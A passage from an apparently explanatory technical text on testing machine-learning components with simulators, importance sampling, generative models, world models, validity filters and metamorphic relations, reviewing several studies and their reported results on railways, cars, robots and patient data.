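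The method has two limits that matter for safety claims. First, it finds a likely failure but does not estimate the total probability of failure. A thousand less likely paths may together be more dangerous than the one it reports. Second, it assumes that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose a camera loses the view of the track for 20 frames. If each loss is an independent event with probability 0.1, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰, and the search would discard that path. But a single event, such as mud landing on the lens, could cause all 20 losses. To account for this, the tester has to think of the mud in advance and include it in the simulator's state.

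### Dense reinforcement learning

Testers need to estimate how often a car will crash as well as find examples of crashes. Shuo Feng and colleagues developed a method for this in a 2023 study in Nature. They trained virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations around the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, the team removed uneventful driving, which teaches these vehicles little, and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The method is called dense reinforcement learning because the remaining training data is dense with such moments. Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that it speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000.

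A test full of dangerous drivers exaggerates the crash rate. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each event by its probability on real roads divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters on the road but once in 100 in the test, and the car crashes in 5% of these cut-ins. The test then produces one crash per 2,000 encounters. Each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate for real roads is one crash per two million encounters.

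By the rule of three, showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres without a crash. A speed-up of 1,000 would reduce that to 300,000 kilometres. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how often people drive dangerously. If cut-ins are really ten times as common as the tester believes, so are the crashes they cause. The method also cannot estimate the risk from behaviour that the virtual vehicles never show.

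### What nobody thought to vary

A search can find surprising combinations of a simulator's existing settings, but it cannot add new settings. Ebadi and colleagues let the tester change the weather, the time of day, the camera's focal length, the text on the plates and pedestrians' clothing. They include no setting for dirt on a plate, so a search through their simulator could not discover that road salt makes plates unreadable. The railway's low inspection cart is the same kind of omission. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify all the relevant influences in advance.

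The best reply is that the list can grow. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers of driving tests already draw on accident records, recordings of ordinary traffic and expert knowledge. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), which tests models on ten kinds of sensor failure, states that its catalogue "cannot be exhaustive" and describes plans to add failures that users report from the field. After the San Francisco power cut, anyone simulating a fleet of driverless cars can add a setting for how many cars request help at the same time.

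Comparing lists from independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the railway and another lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four that neither team listed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, since engineers with similar training tend to think of the same hazards. It would be more useful if one team consisted of track workers, who might well list hazards that engineers overlook, such as the cart.

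Incident reports supply test conditions that nobody has to imagine, but only after something has gone wrong. They are therefore most valuable to other operators, who can add the condition to their tests before they encounter it. Those operators need enough published detail to reproduce the condition, and Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't provide it because it has no breakdown of causes.

Other conditions are easy to name but hard to express as numbers, such as the way rust spreads over a barrel or a crowd moves along a platform. An artist can model examples by hand, but the test will then contain only a few. Some developers instead train a generator on recordings and use it to produce varied examples. These generators include learned world models, which predict how a whole scene will change.

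## Learned generators: models that produce test data

Engineers train a learned generator on recorded examples. The generator then builds each new example from a latent vector, a list of a hundred to several thousand numbers. Similar vectors usually give similar examples, so a tester can change an image gradually by making small changes to the numbers. But a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, such as visibility in metres.

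### From a list of numbers to an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. It also pushes the vectors of the training images towards one standard bell-shaped distribution, which leaves few gaps between them where a vector would decode to a meaningless image. A tester can then draw a random vector from that distribution, or slightly alter the vector of a real photograph, and usually get a plausible image.

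A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other and, unlike a VAE, has no encoder. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. The results are often more realistic than a VAE's, but training is less stable, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of image that the discriminator reliably mistakes for real. For example, a railway GAN that produced only people in orange vests would be a poor source of tests, even if the images were realistic.

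To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a photograph in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, which serves as its latent vector, and removes the noise over many steps, which makes generation slow. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, also takes a text prompt that guides the process.

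### Searching for images that a classifier gets wrong

Most random images from a good generator are ordinary, and a good classifier gets them right. Testers therefore search the latent space for images that it gets wrong. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, wrote a search program that works with all three types of generator:

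1. Take a latent vector, called the seed, whose image the classifier gets right. For a VAE, this is the encoded version of a real test image with a known label. For a GAN or a diffusion model, it is a random vector together with a class label or a prompt.
2. Make 25 variants of the seed by adding a little random noise to every number.
3. Generate an image from each variant and run the classifier on it.
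4. Give each image a fitness score, where lower is better.
5. If any score is negative, save that image and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the ten best vectors. Create 15 new ones by joining the first part of one to the last part of another and adding noise again. Return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

The fitness of an image x is

fitness(x) = confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any other class

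which is negative exactly when the classifier prefers a wrong answer. Suppose the seed gives a handwritten 9, and the classifier's confidence is 0.80 for "9" and 0.15 for "4". The fitness is 0.65. The program then changes the vector z to

z′ = z + δ · ε

where δ is the step size and ε is random noise. If the first two numbers in z are 0.50 and −1.20, δ is 0.1 and the noise is 1.5 and −0.4, they become 0.65 and −1.24. In the new image the loop of the 9 is slightly open, and the confidences are 0.46 for "9" and 0.49 for "4". The fitness is −0.03, so the search ends. Had the confidences been 0.60 and 0.30, the fitness would have been 0.30, and the program would probably have kept the vector for the next round.

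When a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the step size. It also keeps every number in the vector within the range that occurred during the generator's training, because vectors outside that range tend to produce nonsense. The program needs only the classifier's confidences, so a regulator could run it on a component whose internal workings the supplier keeps secret.

Maryam and colleagues tried the program on five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". They began with 100 latent vectors for each generator and task, and used two initial step sizes, one ten times the other. They then asked 364 people, two for each of 182 surveys, what the resulting images showed. The table gives the number of usable tests per 100 starting vectors. A test is usable if the classifier got it wrong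 but people judged that the image belonged to the task and still showed the original class.

| Task | VAE, small / large step | GAN, small / large step | Diffusion, small / large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

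The diffusion model did best on photographs, and the simpler generators did best on digits when the step was large. The generators lost tests at different stages. The VAE's teddy bears were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 seeds. The GAN supplied 85 good seeds. With the large step, the search produced a misclassified image from each of them, but only 23 of those images still showed a teddy bear. Across all runs, about 35% of the misclassified images were usable.

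This is weaker evidence for diffusion as a technique than it seems, because the diffusion model's advantage on photographs may come from its earlier training. The team trained the VAEs and GANs from scratch on the same data as the classifiers. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a vast number of web images and needed only a little extra training. It is also much slower. Generating an ImageNet image took almost two seconds, and a search that used all 250 rounds would take more than three hours, compared with about two minutes for the GAN.

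With the large step, the search succeeded from at least 97% of the seeds on every task. The digit classifier was 99.5% accurate on ordinary images and the ImageNet classifier only 75%, yet the search made both fail from almost every seed. The number of failures therefore reflects the search effort rather than the quality of the component. To compare two suppliers' components, a tester could instead measure how far the search moved from the seed before each one failed. The failures are mainly useful as examples for engineers to study.

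### Aiming the search and restraining it

Randomly changing a latent vector is an inefficient way to find failures and often damages the image. Two papers from 2026 address these problems.

HyNeA, the method that Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) present in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, leaves the latent vector alone and adjusts the generator. It attaches an extra network, copied from parts of the diffusion model, whose influence is zero at the start. The original model stays fixed. For each test, HyNeA generates an image, runs the component on it and calculates a loss with two parts:

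loss = pixel difference from the starting image + distance of the component's answer from a chosen wrong answer

It then computes how each weight in the extra network affects the loss, adjusts the weights slightly and generates the image again. The pixel term keeps the image close to the original. The other term lets the tester choose the mistake, such as classifying a hammerhead shark as a stingray.

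On ImageNet, HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 runs of the classifier per test, depending on the classifier. The search by Maryam and colleagues, in Weissl and colleagues' version, needed about 280 to 700 runs and took two to three times as long. HyNeA always produced the intended kind of mistake, but at least three-quarters of the other method's tests ended in an unrelated class. On street scenes, HyNeA made an object detector miss the chosen objects in every test.

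People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 46% for the older search. This comparison is weak because about 20 people took part and they saw only four images from the older search, two of pizza and two of teddy bears. For the same two classes, Maryam and colleagues' raters had accepted about two-thirds of the diffusion images. The methods also used different diffusion models on ImageNet, and HyNeA's was newer. The evidence that HyNeA needs fewer classifier runs is stronger. However, HyNeA has to trace the loss back through the component to calculate its adjustments, which requires access that a supplier may refuse.

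Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simpler control. Many GANs can pull a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ near zero every image looks like the average one. If a number in w is 2.2 and its average is 0.2, then ψ = 0.6 moves it to 1.4. The team blended vectors from different classes until a classifier changed its answer, and collected 25 such images for each value of ψ. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of its class.

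For handwritten digits, 44% of the images were valid with ψ = 1 and 80% with ψ = 0.6. Each percentage is based on only 25 images, and the 95% intervals are about 24% to 65% and 59% to 93%, so validity probably improved, but by an uncertain amount. On CIFAR-10, the share of valid images rose from 52% to 68%. Diversity, measured as the average visual difference between valid images, fell by about a fifth for digits and a tenth for CIFAR-10.

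The team also tried lowering ψ for each vector only as far as necessary. For digits, this took about 11 starting vectors per valid test instead of 23, and the tests were more varied than with any fixed value. But on CIFAR-10, it took about twice as many vectors as fixing ψ at 0.6. With either approach, images closer to the average are easier to recognise but less unusual, and testers want unusual images.

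### Changing a population of patients

Many models that make important decisions take tables rather than images as input. A hospital's model might use a row of data, such as a patient's age, diagnosis and blood pressure, to predict whether the patient will return within a month. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S Testing, which generates new rows to estimate how well such a model would perform on a small group or a different population.

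Suppose the hospital is about to take over a clinic whose patients are ten years older on average. The tester fits a conditional generator to the hospital's real test set. The generator learns how the other columns, including whether the patient returned, depend on age. The tester then draws ages from the older population, has the generator fill in the other columns, and runs the prediction model on the results. Every synthetic patient has a label because the generator also fills in whether the patient returned.

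Let c be the variables that the tester changes and r all the others, including the answer. The real test set comes from p(r | c) · p⁰(c). The generated one comes from

p(r | c) · pˢ(c)

where pˢ is the shifted distribution. Here pˢ(age) = p⁰(age − 10), which moves the whole age distribution up by ten years. If c contains every input, this is the covariate shift of the opening section, and if c is only the answer, it is label shift. In every case the method assumes that p(r | c) stays the same, for example that an 85-year-old at the clinic resembles an 85-year-old at the hospital.

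To get error bars, the tester trains K generators from different random starting points and estimates the model's accuracy with each. If A₁ to A_K are the estimates, the final estimate and its variance are

μ = (A₁ + … + A_K) / K

σ² = [(A₁ − μ)² + … + (A_K − μ)²] / (K − 1)

Five generators might give accuracies of 81%, 84%, 79%, 83% and 83%. The mean μ is 82%, the squared differences add up to 16, and the standard deviation σ is √(16/4) = 2 points. The reported range is μ ± 2σ, or 78% to 86%. On five medical and financial data sets, ranges from five or ten generators were narrower than ranges from resampling the real test data, and they contained the true value more often. But the width of the range reflects only how much the generators' estimates differ. All the generators learn from the same test set, so an error they share does not widen the range.

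Van Breugel and colleagues checked the estimates against large sets of held-out real data. For groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as young women, the average error was 20.3 with the real test data alone and 11.9 with generated data, presumably in percentage points. The generated data clearly helped, but an estimate that is typically off by 12 points is still of little use for judging whether a model is good enough.

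A harder test used prostate cancer records from the United States and Britain. The team fitted the generator to American patients, gave it the British distribution of some variables, and estimated how accurate seven kinds of model would be on British patients. The estimates were off by 2.3 points on average and ranked the models correctly. Using the American score unchanged gave an error of 25.8 points, and selecting American patients to match the British ones gave 18. Three other methods, which used complete British records without the outcomes, were off by 20 points or more.

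This result is impressive, but all seven models faced the same change of country, so it is closer to a single success than to seven independent ones. The method could fail elsewhere. If British doctors treated the same tumours differently from American doctors, p(r | c) would differ between the countries, and the American data would not show the difference.

### More examples from the same information

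A generator trained on the test set can give better estimates than the test set alone because it adds assumptions, even though it contains no new information. Suppose the hospital's test set has 2,000 patients in their seventies and 20 over ninety. If the model is right for about 80% of the oldest group, an accuracy estimate from those 20 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The generator effectively assumes that the relationship between readmission and both blood pressure and kidney function changes gradually with age. It can then learn most of the pattern from the 2,000 younger patients and use the 20 older ones only to learn how they differ.

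The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

squared error = bias² + variance

The score from the 20 real patients has no bias and a standard deviation of 9, so its typical error is 9 points. If the generator's estimate has a bias of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, its typical error is √(16 + 9) = 5 points. But perhaps most patients over ninety return because they live alone and cannot manage at home, which rarely matters for people in their seventies. The generator's bias might then be 15 points, and its typical error would be more than 15, compared with 9 for the real patients.

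Generating more patients doesn't reduce this bias. With 100,000 synthetic patients, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.1 points, but that is only the precision of the estimate for the generator's version of the group. Van Breugel and colleagues caution that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of real examples, which is when a tester would most want help.

### Learned world models

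A world model is a learned generator that predicts what a system will observe next, given the current situation and the system's action. Testers can run a closed-loop test without a hand-built simulator by feeding the system's actions back into the model.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to decide which tests of a reinforcement learning agent are worth running in a real simulator. It learns from the agent's training log, which records every observation, action and outcome over thousands of attempts. The tester provides a starting situation, such as a parking space to reach and the positions of the other cars. DreamTest then predicts several possible attempts step by step, including the actions the agent would take.

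At each step t of an attempt, the model estimates the probability d_t that the attempt ends there and the probability y_t that such an ending is a failure. The score of the attempt is

s = Σ (probability that the attempt ends at step t) · y_t

Suppose an attempt has three steps. It ends at step 1 with probability 0.1 and, if it continues, at step 2 with probability 0.5. The chances of ending at the three steps are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.45. If the failure probabilities at those steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.36. DreamTest averages the scores of several attempts and sends the situations with the highest averages to the simulator.

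Xu and colleagues tested a parking agent, a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and a small car that steers by camera. They allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted the failures that were not already in the training log.

| System | DreamTest with its best search | Best rival prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Camera-guided car | 12.2 | 6.8 |

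The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random parking layouts led to an average of only 0.5 failures in 50 runs, so any reasonable prediction saves a lot of simulator time. The world model is only roughly accurate, and its predicted paths drift from the real ones. That matters less here than in a final test, because the simulator confirms every failure. But the simulator cannot reveal failures in situations that DreamTest ranked too low to run.

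These counts use a weak standard for "new", requiring only that a failure's settings differ from those of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. With one search method on the camera-guided car, 33 of about 37 failures per run were still exact repeats, because the search began from recorded failures and the model's accurate scores kept it close to them.

### Testing robots in generated video

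Google DeepMind went further and replaced the simulator with a video model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) took Veo 2, which makes videos from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. The retrained model generates the next frames from the current view of a robot's four cameras and the arm movements chosen by the robot's control model (its policy). The policy then uses those frames to choose its next movements. A person watches the resulting eight-second video and decides whether the robot did its task.

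To create unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image model to edit the opening picture. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an object for the robot to handle that was absent from its training data. They then recreated the scenes with real objects and ran more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot.

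For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. To measure ranking mistakes, the team compared each condition with those the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest difference in real success rate. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points, so the conditions that the simulator confused were, on average, similar in difficulty.

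The correlation rests on only four points, one for each kind of change, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. Comparisons of five policies under each kind of change also agreed well with real results, especially for backgrounds and toys. With new objects, all the policies did so badly that they could hardly be ranked. The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so the simulator can help a developer choose between policies but cannot give a regulator an accurate failure rate for a robot.

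The videos also showed how the robots failed. One robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana. In a scene with a person's hand near a red block, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Finding such hazards in video first is safer than finding them with a real person's hand. A single confirmed example is useful even if the simulator's success rates are wrong.

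The model is least reliable at generating contact between objects, particularly small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding something else. This is a serious limitation for testing robots that grasp things, because contact is the most important part of those tests.

### Whether imitation can reach the unknown

All these generators learn to imitate recorded data, but testers want conditions that nobody has recorded. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) defines synthetic data as the output of a model fitted to real data to mimic at least part of its distribution. Weissl and colleagues describe what generative testing produces as "novel, in-distribution test cases". On this view, a generator trained on railway images from April to October will produce many new summer scenes and no snow. The usual ways of keeping tests valid make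 the problem worse, because they keep latent vectors within the range of the training data or pull them towards the average.

A generator can recombine what it has learned. For example, if its training images show snow on empty track and people in sunshine, it can generate images of people in snow. This is useful because any test set lacks most combinations of conditions. 3S Testing does something similar when it generates data in which a rare kind of patient is common.

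Recombination works only if the parts don't affect each other in ways the data never showed. People in a snowstorm lean forward, pull up their hoods and have snow on their shoulders, so a figure from a summer photograph placed in a snowy scene may be much easier to detect than a person in a real snowstorm. Van Breugel and van der Schaar stress that simulated shifts depend on assumptions about what changes and what stays the same, and that these assumptions need to be checked for each case.

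DreamTest shows how uneven the results can be. One measure of its predictions is the chance that it ranks a random failing layout above a random passing one, where 50% is guesswork. This was about 82% for familiar parking layouts and still 81% for starting positions beyond the range in the training log. It fell to 63%, no better than a much simpler method, for parking spaces that had never been the goal in training.

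The other reply is that a generator can learn from much more data than the component it tests, so its training data may include conditions that the component's data lacks. The pink brush was not in the robot policy's training data, but Veo was trained on an enormous collection of videos, which very likely included brushes. This reply works well for the railway's missing snow, because the web has many images of snow.

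Broad training on web data still leaves gaps, because views from the front of a train and recordings of what a particular gripper does to a soft pouch are rare on the web. A broadly trained generator also loses some of its advantage as developers build components from models with similarly broad training. The Gemini Robotics policies, for example, start from a model that had already learned from images and text. If a generator and a component have learned from much the same data, they may have the same gaps, and the generator will then rarely produce the cases the component most needs to be tested on.

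Someone also has to ask for the unfamiliar condition, as with a hand-built simulator. The robot faced a pink brush because a person thought of adding one. A language model could suggest many unusual situations for the railway, including some its engineers had missed, but would draw them from what people have already written about.

The objection is therefore right about truly novel conditions but too pessimistic about those merely absent from the component's data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that even an unreliable generated test can show where a model might fail, which helps developers decide which expensive real data to collect. A railway could also test how well its own generator handles conditions missing from the generator's training data. It could leave out every picture of a tunnel, generate tunnels, and compare the component's accuracy on them with its accuracy on real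 ones. If the two matched for tunnels, and then for level crossings and snow, the railway would have some reason to trust the generator on another missing condition.

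## Whether generated tests are valid and predict real results

When a component gets a generated example wrong, the fault may lie in the component or in the example. To find out which, a tester has to check four things:

- Validity: can a person recognise the example as belonging to the task?
- Label preservation: does it still have the correct answer that its starting example had?
- Realism: could it pass for a real recording?
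- Prediction: does performance on such examples indicate performance in the field?

An example can pass one check and fail another. Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 5 and makes four new images.

| Generated image | Recognisable digit? | Still a 5? | Looks like a real scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 on a chequered grey background | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neat 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Natural pen strokes that form no digit | No | No | Yes |
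| A 5 in ordinary handwriting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The neat 6 does the most harm because the test program still expects a 5, so it records an error when the classifier correctly answers "6". The table has no column for prediction because prediction is a property of a whole set of examples. A thousand ordinary 5s could pass the other three checks and still fail to predict how well the classifier reads envelopes that got wet in the post.

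### Five generators and 220 human judges

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five programs that alter an image until a classifier gives a wrong answer. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a learned image generator. DeepJanus traces a digit as curves, bends them and redraws the digit.

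The tasks were to classify handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every program made 100 images that started as a 5 for the handwritten digits, and another 100 for the house numbers. For ImageNet, each program made 20 images that started as a pizza, except DeepJanus, which the researchers left out because they found no good way to describe photographs as curves. They then asked 220 crowd workers what the images showed. Two workers judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image whose judges disagreed about its validity, including about a quarter of the house numbers.

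Each cell in the table shows the percentage of images that people judged valid, followed by the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Program | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
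| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

Images that no longer matched their labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. About 8 in 100 were therefore real errors by the classifier, so counting all 100 would overstate its failures about twelvefold. On average across the five programs, 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

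The house-number results probably exaggerate the problem. DLFuzz makes nearly invisible changes that should not turn a 5 into another digit, yet people gave half of its valid house numbers a different label. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have trouble reading even the unaltered ones. Ratings of unaltered photographs would show how many of the label changes the generators caused. The study also used only one starting class per task, and other digits may be easier or harder to change by accident. Maryam and colleagues covered more classes and also found that many labels had changed.

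### Filters that reject the unfamiliar

Asking people about every image is slow, so testers use automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella tried two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The steps are:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the component under test.
2. Give it a generated image and measure how much the rebuilt copy differs from the original. This difference is the reconstruction error.
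3. Reject the image if the error is above a threshold.

The method works because an autoencoder copies well what it has often seen. Suppose it has learned from white digits on black backgrounds and receives a 5 on a grey background with brightness 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1. It may rebuild the 5 correctly but make the background black. Each background pixel then adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error, so 600 of them add 54. A 5 that has turned into a neat 6 produces almost no error, because the training data contain thousands of 6s. The filter would therefore reject the 5 on grey, which is still a valid test, and accept the 6, which is still labelled 5.

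The two validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and uses it to set a threshold that would reject a chosen share of those images, one in 10,000 in this study. DAIV also needs a collection of images that clearly don't belong, such as pictures of clothing when the task is digits, and picks the threshold that best separates the two collections. Its autoencoder also estimates the uncertainty for each pixel.

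On average over the three tasks, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. A filter that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than either validator did, because people accepted about 90% of the images on which both raters agreed. People rejected 95 images, 30 of which were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. DAIV rejected all 30 of those and SelfOracle 29, but both validators rejected nearly every house number from DeepJanus. Of the other 65 images that people rejected, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

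DeepJanus turns a colour photograph of a house number into a flat black-and-white shape. The automated validator DAIV accepted none of these shapes and another, SelfOracle, accepted one, but people accepted 61%. On ImageNet, the validators instead accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as a jumble of unrelated pieces. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoder had learned so many colours and textures from ImageNet that it could copy almost anything.

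A filter that rejects images unlike its training data can remove the out-of-distribution tests it is meant to validate. If a railway trains a filter on its images from April to October, the filter will reject snow because those images don't include it, which is also why the railway wanted to test snow. SelfOracle was built to warn of unfamiliar conditions while a car is driving, so a tester who uses it as a validator discards the images that would have triggered the warning.

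Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what the images mean. A railway could also train its filter on a wider range of images than the component was trained on, including images of snow on other lines. Before using any filter, the railway should test it on real but unusual photographs. If the filter rejects 15 of 20 real photographs of people in snow, it can't be relied on to judge whether generated snow images are valid. It may still help to rank images for human inspection, as long as people make the final decision.

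### Checking consistency without a label

A valid test example also needs a correct answer, and the difficulty of supplying one for a generated example is called the oracle problem. Most generators copy the answer from the starting example and keep the changes small, but a 5 that is changed into a neat 6 then keeps the label 5. A hand-built simulator avoids such errors because it records where it places every object. However, it cannot supply an answer that people have not agreed on, such as how far a car should swerve around a half-hidden obstacle.

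A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a model's answers to two related inputs should compare. The tester can check it without knowing the correct answer to either input. For example, if a steering model is given a mirrored picture of a road, it should turn the wheel by the same angle in the opposite direction. If someone adds light snow to a picture of a person on a railway track, a component that detects people should still report a person.

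Such rules hold only within limits. Nobody expects a camera to find a person in a blizzard that hides the whole track. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025), the researchers therefore apply the rules only inside the operational design domain. Let x be an image, G(x) an altered version of it and S the system under test. In simplified form, their rule is

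|S(x) − S(G(x))| ≤ ε, provided that x and G(x) both satisfy every condition of the domain

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate. Suppose ε is 1 degree and the model steers 3 degrees to the left. If it steers 3.4 degrees to the left after the program adds snow, it passes. If it steers 5 degrees to the right, it fails. If the altered image breaks a condition of the domain, the program discards it and makes another.

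Someone still has to decide whether an image satisfies the operating conditions. For example, a railway might allow normal running when visibility is at least 600 metres. A simulator with a visibility setting can check this directly, but an image generator prompted to "add snow" has no such setting, so a person or another program must estimate the visibility from the picture. Mistakes near the limit will produce false failures.

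Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to alter road images from driving simulator recordings, some of which ended in a crash. They slightly changed the background, added snow, or narrowed the lane. None of these changes affected the lane's direction, so the steering should have stayed nearly the same. The researchers treated any larger change in steering as a warning of a crash. Snow worked best, giving warnings for 141 of 196 crashes (72%), and 66% of its warnings were correct.

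The snow rule looks much better than SelfOracle in the paper's results, partly because it was tested on 480 normal cases and SelfOracle on 2,848. SelfOracle's best version warned of 55% of crashes, and 37% of its warnings were correct. The snow rule raised a false alarm in 15% of normal cases, compared with about 6% for SelfOracle. At its 15% rate, the snow rule would have raised about 427 false alarms on 2,848 normal cases, and only a quarter of its warnings would have been correct. It did catch more crashes than SelfOracle, as methods that raise alarms more readily usually do.

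A metamorphic relation checks only that a component's answers are consistent, so a component that misses the same person with and without snow passes. Like an ordinary test, it also requires the generated image to keep the correct label. If the image generator paints over the person while adding snow, the component correctly changes its answer, but the test records a failure. Metamorphic relations are therefore most useful for screening large numbers of unlabelled images, with a reviewer checking the pairs that break a relation.

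### Ranking models

Developers use synthetic results to rank components, to look for kinds of failure that also occur in reality, and to estimate how often a component will fail. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose two suppliers' components find 95% and 90% of people in real snow, but 70% and 60% in simulated snow. The simulator ranks them correctly but overestimates the better component's miss rate as 30% instead of 5%. The Veo video simulator for robots had the same weakness.

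A study of flood cameras shows that a high correlation can easily mislead. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Semantic Segmentation of Waterbodies in Out-of-Distribution Situations*, Ioannou, Thalatam and Georgescu (2024) generated 9,200 labelled images of rivers, streets and other scenes with water. Their program varied 14 properties, including the water's colour, level and reflections, fog density, and raindrops on the lens. The task was to mark which pixels show water, scored by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area marked as water in both the model's output and the label, divided by the area marked in at least one of them.

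The researchers trained and tested nine network designs on ATLANTIS, a collection of real photographs, and then again on the synthetic images. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89. They concluded that results on the synthetic data are a very good proxy for how models behave on unfamiliar real data.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because every model was tested on images from the same collection as its training images. A design that learns well from real photographs also tends to learn well from synthetic ones, which helps in choosing a design. But no model trained on clear photographs was tested on finding water in real or synthetic fog. Testing the claim would require training the models on real photographs and comparing their scores on synthetic fog with their scores on real fog.

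The correlation also depends largely on one design, DANet, which scored 0.73 on the real images while the other eight scored between 0.825 and 0.853. Without DANet, the correlation falls to about 0.55, which could easily be chance with only eight points. Models trained only on synthetic images had an average IoU of 0.61 on the real images, compared with 0.82 for models trained on real ones. Ioannou and colleagues point out that 0.61 is far better than the 0.38 of networks with random starting weights, but that is a weak baseline. When tested on real images, DANet was the weakest design after training on real images but the second best after training on synthetic ones.

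In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison much closer to the one the flood study needed. They used models trained on ordinary street scenes to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They tested each model on street scenes with the 15 artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C at medium strength, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

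| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average corruption score predicts fairly well which model will do better in bad conditions overall. The results for individual corruptions are less consistent. Artificial snow ranked the models well even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person, so a corruption can be predictive without looking realistic. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker.

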